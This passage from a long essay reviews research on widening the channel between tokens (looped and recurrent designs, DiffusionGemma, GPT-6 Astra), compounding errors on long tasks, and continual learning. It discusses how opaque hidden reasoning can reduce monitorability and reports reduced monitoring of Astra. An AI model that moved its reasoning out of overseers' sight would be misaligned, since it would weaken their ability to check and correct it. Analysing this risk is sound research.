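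| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | New model, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Turning the feedback on raises the new model's score by two points on average. With feedback off, the model is about as good as a standard one trained on the same amount of text, so the improvement comes from the channel. Because of the extra passes, training took as much computing as an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens, and a standard model with that budget would probably score somewhere between the first column and the last. The new design has a real advantage, but a small one for a channel that can carry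 more than a thousand times as much information as a token.

Before instruction training, the model also wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on, as we would expect if it no longer had to spell everything out. The effect weakened after this training, which used ordinary written solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that copying them made the model wordy again.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model used the channel only over very short distances. They took four solutions averaging 420 tokens and tried to rebuild the cache from the text alone. Three parallel passes recovered the model's top choice for the next token at 99.88% of positions. In three passes, a vector can travel through the new channel only as far as the next two tokens. If the model had been developing a hidden train of thought over hundreds of tokens, three passes couldn't have reproduced it. Any information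 it needed beyond that distance must have been in the text or have reached later tokens through ordinary attention.

The model never had a chance to learn long hidden chains, because its training passes carried feedback over two tokens at most. So the result may not mean that such chains are of little use. Lunt could fairly reply that nobody has yet trained a model to think for a long time without words. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a wider channel alone would greatly improve a model.

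### Which lost results matter

*Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) tests whether the last layer is the right place to take the vector from. In two models, feeding back the output of a slightly earlier block worked better, the seventh of eight in one and the eighth of ten in the other. The paper suggests that the last layer specialises in choosing the next token, which the next pass receives anyway.

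In its full design, every layer can read the previous token's results from its own level and all the levels above, and can weight them differently for each token. Training used two parallel passes for the last quarter of the run. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, the design lowered the average prediction error by 0.022 to 0.024 nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits:

0.024 / ln 2 ≈ 0.035 bits per token

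That is a small change, but small changes in prediction error can be hard to get by other means. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the improvement matched that from training on 1.38 times as much text. The largest model's average score on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. The design beat the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes.

A simpler version read only the previous token's results from the same sublayer (an attention step or a feed-forward block) and the next three above it. It kept 89 to 94% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from letting results move down by a layer or two. This looks more like removing the small delay that arises when layer 30 can't read what it computed one token ago than like freeing a finished insight stuck at the top of the network.

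The improvement was about the same at all three sizes, so there is no sign that it will disappear or grow in larger models. The leading models are hundreds of times bigger, and much of their reasoning ability comes from reinforcement learning, which neither paper combined with feedback.

### What makes feedback expensive to train

The extra passes cost Wang and colleagues between 28% and 50% more computing in their largest runs. That is a modest price, but it buys feedback over only a couple of tokens. To teach a model to prepare a vector that will be useful 100 steps later, training has to trace an error back through all 100 steps, and the correction gets multiplied by a new factor at each one. If the typical factor is 0.9, almost nothing arrives:

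0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

If it is 1.1, the correction becomes nearly 14,000 times too large. Recurrent networks have long had this instability. Cutting off the correction after a few steps avoids the problem, but then the model doesn't learn to plan more than those few steps ahead.

Reinforcement learning has a different problem. It works by making some tokens more likely, but a hidden vector isn't chosen from a list, so it has no probability to raise. Kshirsagar cites a group that applied reinforcement learning to a Coconut-style model and got no improvement. Kshirsagar also reports that Ouro's developers found no significant gain, though they partly blamed their software. The chess model did learn to make more legal moves through reinforcement learning, but apparently without relying on its hidden-vector reasoning.

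Developers can still use the method that taught models to reason well in text on a full-bandwidth model, because such a model still writes tokens. But they often train a model on attempts that an older version of it wrote, and they need to calculate how likely the current version is to write the same text. That calculation requires the current version's hidden states, and computing them exactly means replaying the attempt token by token. Wang and colleagues propose two approximations but say that they haven't tested either. If the method works badly on vectors, developers could lose more from worse training than they gain from a wider channel.

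Once a model is in use, the extra computation and time it needs depend on its design. The full-bandwidth transformer adds less than 1% to the computation for each token because it reuses a vector the model has already produced. A looped model has to finish its extra passes before it can choose a token, so it generates each token more slowly than a model that runs the same layers once. The whole output might not take noticeably longer if the looped model needs fewer tokens.

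### DiffusionGemma

A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage and then revises all of it at once. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses the same transformer as Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model that writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens. At each step it predicts all 256, keeps the predictions with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Later words can influence earlier ones, so the model can settle on a conclusion before filling in the reasons.

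The model also carries one vector per position from each step to the next. This vector is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each. The next step therefore receives a blend of the likely tokens instead of the single token that ordinary sampling would have kept.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured the model's opaque serial depth with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method. The standard Gemma model has a depth of at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma may take up to 48 steps, and if nobody can interpret the vectors it passes between them, its depth is

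608,016 / 21,235 ≈ 28.6 times

as great. In practice it usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts this to about a third. If people can interpret the vectors, the depth is only 1.1 times that of the standard model.

To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues limited the vector at each position to a blend of the eight most likely tokens, or of the tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither limit lowered scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. With the 3% limit, most of the tokens in the blend were the word that ended up at that position, a similar word, or a word from nearby in the text. The vectors contained guesses about the text, with little sign of a separate line of thought.

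A model that could use vectors of thousands of numbers did equally well when limited to a handful of tokens and their weights. This supports the suspicion that the useful part of a vector is small. The evidence comes from only one design, which builds its vectors from word embeddings and so pushes them towards words from the start. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read.

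DiffusionGemma also does less sequential work in total than its high figure suggests. To write 256 tokens, the standard model needs 256 passes, with a combined depth of about 5.4 million, while DiffusionGemma needs at most 48, with a combined depth of about 608,000. More of DiffusionGemma's sequential work is hidden, but it does much less of that work overall. Its design makes writing faster but is poorly suited to the long hidden chains of reasoning that sceptics think transformers need.

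### How deep GPT-6 Astra is

Leading models still reason in text, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The main possible exception is GPT-6 Astra. At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design like Geiping and colleagues', and that OpenAI was limiting use of the design to keep the written reasoning legible. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique, according to a third-hand account in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

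Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces the post, and Sheffield and colleagues also quote it.

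He was answering two worries. One was that Astra might do much of its thinking where nobody could read it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The other worry was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Several experts told Kahn this, and Kokotajlo made the same point to Pachocki directly.

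Taken at face value, the statement is reassuring on the first worry. A 32-layer model that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and nobody objected when developers added layers in the ordinary way. Raschka also points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. The essay's guess is that Astra runs its loop three or four times. A model like that still has to write to solve a long problem, so the token bottleneck remains.

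The statement leaves a good deal open:

- OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside can turn the factor of two into a number of layers. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but only as an illustration.
- It isn't clear whether Pachocki meant the depth for each token or for a whole answer. Wang and colleagues' design adds no depth to a single pass, so even a full-bandwidth model would satisfy the first reading. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, though, full-bandwidth feedback over 1,000 tokens would raise the hidden depth of a standard 94-layer model from about 7,520 to about 7.5 million.
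- Greenblatt noted that the number of loops might work like a dial, set low for now but easy to turn up, perhaps after a little extra training. Huginn can run 64 loops, although it averaged 32 in training.

A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. Ward and colleagues' experiments on open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's time horizon without written reasoning. Doubling the layers would then give

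log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6 doublings

and take a horizon of three minutes to about 19. The essay's writer, who worked on those experiments, isn't very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than new layers do. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this, says that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

Informal tests since Astra's release do suggest a jump in how much a model can reason without writing. With written reasoning suppressed, Astra followed chains of simple operations about three times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. It also answered questions that required looking up four or five facts in a row, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. Looping would explain this well, since it lets a model use the same layers several times to look up facts. But Astra differs from Sol in other ways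 that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and these tests don't measure how much looping helps when the model can also reason in text.

OpenAI's later comments concern monitoring more than depth. According to Mint's opinion column *Caution*, OpenAI acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Pachocki had already written that this ability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on the architecture. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* described a recent change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before each token. The article also reported that three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed had worried about how legible its models would remain. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

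Pachocki's factor of two covers the models OpenAI had in early September, so it may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company had released by late November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes that model as very intelligent and very unwise. Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture.

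## Memory, learning and errors over long tasks

Feeding vectors back into a model's early layers would let more information pass from one token to the next. It would not stop the model from making mistakes, give it unlimited room for its notes or let it get better at a job by doing it. Any of these limits could hold AI back even if developers removed the token bottleneck.

### Mistakes that multiply

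Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about errors in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model builds each token on the ones before it. Suppose each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, this gives a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, as in the opening section, and about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000.

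Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish with probability *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*)

A model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% extends that to 6,931 steps. This tenfold gain comes from raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99%, which would barely show up on an ordinary test. So even if LeCun's assumptions hold, they limit progress only if error rates stop falling.

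The assumptions are also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster in a few key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. Clustering makes long answers more reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as it might when most of an answer follows from a few decisions. If the expected number of errors stays the same, clustering barely changes the chance of success, which is about 60% for both 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate and 1,000 tokens with a 0.05% error rate.

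Data from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) allow a rough check of whether errors are independent. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters attempted chains of linked actions in a Gmail-like app, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 60% of single actions. The middle column shows the expected success rate on longer chains if each action independently had a 60% chance of success.

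| Linked actions | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 40% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6.7% |

The formula underestimated the success rate on the longest chains by a factor of about ten, though a model that fails 93% of the time still isn't much use. Successes probably cluster, since a model that has found its way around an app for three steps is more likely to manage the fourth. The actions in the longer chains may also have been easier.

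The other assumption is that mistakes are final. If a model catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With *e* at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, a model finishes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. At 10,000 steps, its success rate is back to 37%. Repairing a constant share of errors therefore makes longer tasks possible, but the success rate still falls as tasks get longer.

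A reliable outside check helps more. Suppose software checks the work after every 100 steps, and the model redoes any block that fails. If each block succeeds 90.5% of the time, a job of 10,000 steps takes about 10% more work than it would without errors. With no check until the end, the model would need an average of about 22,000 attempts at the whole job. Tests and formal proofs often provide such checks in programming and mathematics.

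Without one, the model has to notice its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, finding where, and fixing it. A model that succeeded at each 90% of the time would repair only 73% of its errors. The paper also suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge the steps of other AI agents. In long runs, their ability to find the first mistake dropped more than their ability to judge individual steps. Performance generally dropped less for leading models than for small open ones.

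*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent accepts a wrong intermediate result and builds the rest of its work on it. Training may help models recover from such errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) randomly corrupts a recurrent model's intermediate values during training, so that the model has to learn to spot and correct the errors.

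### Adding numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They gave each model a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received a word, looked up the matching number and added it to a running total.

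All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns. That is an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn:

0.5^(1/15) ≈ 0.955

Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put a chosen share of wrong totals into the history, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Training on text may explain this, because a document with many mistakes is likely to contain more.

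Self-conditioning can't make a flawless run less likely, since a run without mistakes has none to copy. It matters for tasks that allow some mistakes, because it makes recovery harder. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the error rate at step *t*, if the rate after a clean history is *q* and earlier errors add to it with strength *c*:

*q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1)

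With *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 0.2%, the error rate passes 0.7% by step 1,000, and the model has made about three errors by then instead of one. This is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't fit it to data.

Written reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before answering, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to give the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Their reasoning also didn't refer to earlier turns, which may have kept past errors from affecting new answers.

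Another test gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate per addition that this implies if errors are independent. It excludes mistakes the model corrected before answering.

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fewer than 2 | above 10% |
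| DeepSeek R1, with reasoning | about 200 | 0.11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | over 1,000 | below 0.023% |

R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 and has the same basic architecture, so most of that improvement came from training and from writing out its reasoning. The token bottleneck also can't explain much of the failure over many turns without written reasoning. The total after 100 additions has at most four digits, which take only a few tokens, and the model wrote it down each time.

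The task is artificial. A spreadsheet can do it perfectly, every step is the same, and the model needs only the latest total. But a long research project has many kinds of steps, and some depend on decisions made weeks earlier.

### Long runs in 2026

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a much less forgiving task: computing MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a piece of data into a short code. One wrong bit along the way ruins the result. A language model had to carry the exact intermediate values through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the last. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would be flawless. The paper presents its result as evidence against pessimism based on multiplying error rates. It made the arithmetic reliable by repeating small operations and comparing the answers, which uses more computation to improve accuracy.

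Models are less reliable when extra text interrupts a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into long runs of trivial steps. The insertions harmed the model's work on the current step far less than they harmed a counter that it wrote down and read back at every step. A wider hidden channel might protect such a counter, but keeping the count with a line of ordinary code would too.

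The newest models still get worse over long runs. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on one task was about four-fifths lower for 13-step sequences than for short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The network was the same, so much of the decline depended on the software around it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating a model's contribution from its software's as an open problem. It also leaves open whether reliability over long tasks improves with scale at all.

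Models also make errors in choosing a plan, not only in carrying it out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choosing between ways to continue a long project. They did worse the further ahead the consequences lay. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of the related model Luna by 2.2. The models already reasoned longest about the choices they got wrong most often. The paper suggests that the evidence needed to choose correctly appeared only later in the project.

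Choosing the wrong research direction is a more serious problem for wildly superhuman AI than arithmetic slips, because a model has no quick way to check for it. People face the same difficulty, and experts get better at these choices over years of seeing how their earlier ones turned out.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

Mozer and colleagues' case for recurrence concerns a different difficulty with long tasks. They describe tracking a situation as a repeated update,

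*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *s* is the state of the world and *x* is the latest piece of news. In the problem with five cups, *s* is the current order and *x* is the next instruction. Each new order builds on the last one, so it has to form at least one layer higher. If the first forms at layer 10, a 94-layer model that updated the order one instruction at a time would run out of layers after 85 instructions.

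A transformer can often avoid this. It can combine instructions in pairs, as the section on theory explained, or split the state into parts and update each separately, as when a story follows two people in different places. Very often it can just look up the last relevant sentence. Mozer and colleagues accept this but point out that proving a shortcut exists doesn't show that training will find it.

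Their examples of failure are less convincing than their diagram. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". Its answers put the number below 60, then below 41, then above 70. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its written reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The first model could have avoided the contradiction by rereading its own answers, and Mozer and colleagues say that the second model's chosen number was still in its input. Both models failed to use information they already had, and neither game required more layers than the model had.

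Looping a model's layers postpones the problem without solving it, since results still move upwards from one token to the next. Mozer and colleagues therefore discuss several other remedies:

- A model can pass its state sideways within a layer, from one token to the next. The simplest designs of this kind can track no more than a transformer can. Newer versions of one called DeltaNet can track more and still train in parallel, which suggests that the tradeoff between parallel training and serial power is less strict than Merrill and Sabharwal feared.
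- A model can update its state once per sentence or block instead of once per token, so training needs fewer sequential steps.
- Developers can train an ordinary transformer first and add recurrence only near the end, much as Wang and colleagues did.

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for routine tracking. People may talk themselves through a calculus problem, but they don't keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related. It is fair to call this wasteful, but a model that can write the current state in a few words needs only a few tokens per update. Limited depth would be a barrier only if the state were too large or too hard to describe for the model to keep writing it down.

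### What a context window can hold

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. If Qwen3-235B could read a million tokens, its key-value cache for that context would take up about 193 gigabytes, compared with 470 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each. So a full window could in principle hold a lot of what a model had worked out.

A model that writes 100 tokens a second also fills a million-token context window in less than three hours. It then has to continue from a summary, a step developers call compaction, and it loses much more than a person does when returning to a project after lunch. A 5,000-token summary replaces 200 times as much text, and the cached results for the old text are lost too.

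A wider channel between tokens might not help with this. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from the last layer's vector at the final token, the vector that a full-bandwidth design would feed back. He froze small models and trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token texts from that vector alone. The second network recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input.

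Larger models did only modestly better. The test requires exact words, so a model could grasp the general meaning well and still score poorly. But the results suggest that next-token prediction teaches a model to look back at the text when it needs something rather than carry a full summary forward. Badger could get better memories by changing the training objective, so the vector's size was not the main limit.

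Notes have practical problems too. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, treated any note at the start of its context as important and kept bringing up an irrelevant one about apples, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that models will use notes and long contexts better, making this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. That seems likely for the facts of a project, such as which tests failed and what the client wants.

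Practice gives a person more than facts. A programmer who has worked on one large system for years notices a suspicious line of code without searching for it and knows which shortcuts will cause trouble later. Notes from those years might help a newcomer but wouldn't make them an expert.

### Byrnes's case for a different algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes this argument in detail in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He says that discussions of continual learning concentrate on losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. A 15-year-old can't become a world expert by getting a better notebook, and no context window can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, because in both cases the learner has to change.

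His first example is a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds of practice. Suppose a transformer is trained on a record of the whole process to predict the program's moves. It might learn to play like a beginner or an expert. But he argues that once its weights are fixed, it can't imitate the program's improvement, because its temporary internal results would have to reproduce millions of changes to the weights of the program's neural network.

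In Byrnes's second example, developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because each concept depends on others it doesn't know and it processes the text "with fresh eyes" in every forward pass. A human student would also be lost at first, but after a few weeks her brain would have changed, and the same sentences would make sense.

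The phrase "fresh eyes" overstates the problem, as Lunt did. The cache keeps what the model computed about matrices in chapter one, and higher layers can use it in chapter five. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes relies on the narrower claim that the number of layers limits how many new concepts can build on one another. If each concept took ten layers to form, a 94-layer model could form a chain of nine before it had to write something down.

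One commenter replied that writing removes this limit. The model could write out its new understanding of a matrix, and its early layers could process that explanation at later tokens. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that it can use well. Byrnes answered that this only adds another page to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass.

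Byrnes grants that a model could do anything in a trivial sense, because it could write out the steps of any computer program, including a learning algorithm. But this would be too slow to matter much in practice. Writing out every value in a small network of a million parameters, at three tokens each, takes more than eight hours at 100 tokens a second. Repeating this for a million rounds of learning would take about 950 years. A model with access to a computer could instead run the learning algorithm as ordinary code, but Byrnes says the learning then comes from the code that changes the weights.

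Another commenter asked whether it would help to let the first layer read the last layer's results from the previous token. It should help a great deal if Byrnes's objection is about depth, but would change little if real understanding has to be in the weights, as he also says. With more depth, the model could feed a new concept back into the first layer and use it to build the next one. Byrnes gives better reasons for the objection about depth than for the one about weights. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he wrote, so his prediction remains a guess.

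Byrnes also cites reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is truly new. An AI solved the unit distance problem by applying an existing idea from another subfield, so that result doesn't contradict those reports. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his essay that language models can't reach superintelligence.

### How much new learning AI needs

Some replies accept much of this but question how much it matters. The commenter who defended written explanations thought that AI could automate AI research without learning any new concepts as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy discoveries left. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do most eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. If so, a model could do a great deal of expert work without updating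 its weights.

Developers can also train each new model on what users and researchers did with the last one, so the series improves even though no single model does. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic adds successful coding sessions to its training data and releases a new model every month. According to the essay, this might produce very powerful coding agents, but it would not be continual learning.

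Retraining has the advantage over human experience that every copy of the new model gains what any copy learned. But if copies work 30 times as fast as people, they do two and a half years' worth of human work in a month between updates, and until the next update they can learn from that work only through notes.

Faster updates may be possible. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The method adds new information to the weights without a long training run, but storing a document is much easier than developing ideas that no document contains.

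### Experiments on learning one thing after another

The traditional worry about updating a model is that it forgets old skills as it learns new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including rewriting the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compressed memories. In one test the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. A method that rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above where they started. It trains the model on new material while keeping its predictions close to its earlier ones.

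The same caution hurt when facts changed. The second test used four monthly copies of Wikipedia and asked about both changed and unchanged facts. The cautious method's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Reinforcement learning did best among the methods that change weights. It raised the score on changed facts by 1.6 points on average without losing the unchanged ones. But it made the model worse when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where the right answer is mostly noise.

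No method was best in every case, and most gains were small. But the model was small and didn't reason before answering, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) got better results with one that did. The paper used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. The model's average score over ten tests rose from 61.6% to 69.9%. Its score on AIME problems rose from 33% to 45% during the mathematics stage, then to 57% while it trained on other subjects.

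So forgetting is not inevitable, at least over four stages. But in both studies, people chose the subjects and supplied material with known answers. Neither study tested whether a model could invent a useful concept, recognise its value without being given the answers, and store it in its weights. Byrnes thinks a closed group of language models can't do this. A commenter pointed to a recent system that uses the proof-checking program Lean to decide what is worth learning from, and Byrnes replied that people did mathematics for a long time without a proof checker.

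### Barriers and extra costs

Arithmetic mistakes, crowded context windows and the upward drift of a model's state can all make AI more expensive. A company can address these problems by paying for repeated checks, more written notes and software that saves the state exactly. The costs could make some projects too expensive, but they fall as models get cheaper and more accurate, and none of the problems has an obvious point where more spending stops helping.

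Poor judgement about distant consequences is harder to fix by spending money, because the necessary feedback won't exist for years. A recurrent network would have to wait for it too. This could stop AI from becoming wildly superhuman in fields that depend on slow experiments, without stopping it in mathematics and much of programming.

Fixed weights come closest to a true barrier for a single model. A model that can't absorb new concepts could not spend a century developing a science in a sealed data centre, which is Byrnes's test of a real "country of geniuses". But transformers already learn by changing their weights during training, and developers choose to stop training before release. Updating every customer's copy separately would be expensive. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that it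 would also undermine safety testing, because the model in use after six months would no longer be the one evaluators tested.

A company that retrained its model monthly wouldn't need to solve those problems. A model working at 30 times human speed would do a century of human work in 40 months, and could be updated 40 times along the way. Fixed weights between updates would only slow the work down, provided each update can add concepts that the previous model worked out. In experiments so far, updates have mostly sharpened skills and stored facts. If they can't do more than that, Byrnes is right that someone still has to find a different learning algorithm, and a wider channel between tokens won't be a substitute.

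## What the record shows and what evidence would tell the views apart

Byrnes thinks models must change their weights to make discoveries, and Lunt thinks they need a wider channel. Both claims are hard to settle by argument, but Lunt also made predictions for the end of 2027, which was 13 months away at the end of November 2026.

### Lunt's list with a year to go

Lunt's list also covers self-driving cars, humanoid robots and AI companions, but the table includes only the items relevant to how capable language models can become.

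| Prediction for the end of 2027 | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Failing |
| AI still can't produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Failing in mathematics, undecided elsewhere |
| Language models still reason in text, not neuralese | Holding |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
| AI can stay on task much longer without supervision | Holding |
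| AI is still not meaningfully self-improving | Undecided |
| AI doesn't substantially speed up software projects | Undecided |

The first item is about opinion, and some people do hold the view Lunt expected. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that many would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. By November, though, the public argument was about how fast AI was accelerating. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, seems to be coming in 2027 after all. The article notes that people with such fears remain a small group. But the sceptic it quotes complains that the evidence for acceleration is incomplete, which is far from a consensus that progress has stalled.

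In a footnote, Lunt also made the stronger claim that models were already plateauing in 2025 and that better reasoning and agency were hiding it. One could explain away almost any later success like that. The fairest test is probably what models can do without writing. Ward and colleagues found that their horizon there is about three minutes and doubles roughly every year, which is slow growth but not a plateau.

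"Except by accident" is also hard to define, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and any success could be called luck. Lunt has since said he will give an AI credit only for a breakthrough it makes by itself. The mathematical results described below come close enough to that standard to count against his view.

As far as outsiders can tell, models still reason in text. Even if GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, as the press reported, its last-layer conclusions reach the next token's early layers only as text, so Lunt's prediction holds.

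On software, Lunt put his own productivity gain from AI at less than 25%. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten, and neither measures how much sooner anyone finishes a project.

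### Capability scores and time horizons

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is nearly 16 points a year, against the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the trend since 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points go with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success:

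15.7 / 5 ≈ 3.1 doublings a year

or one about every four months. On this index, the best public models have kept to their earlier pace.

METR's own horizons, which use a 50% success rate, have also risen quickly. METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months later, at 320 minutes. It found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days for the same period using its previous set of tasks, so the estimate depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

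Then the models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January task set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. METR released a new version of the test with much longer tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these abilities is getting harder.

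The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to check this.

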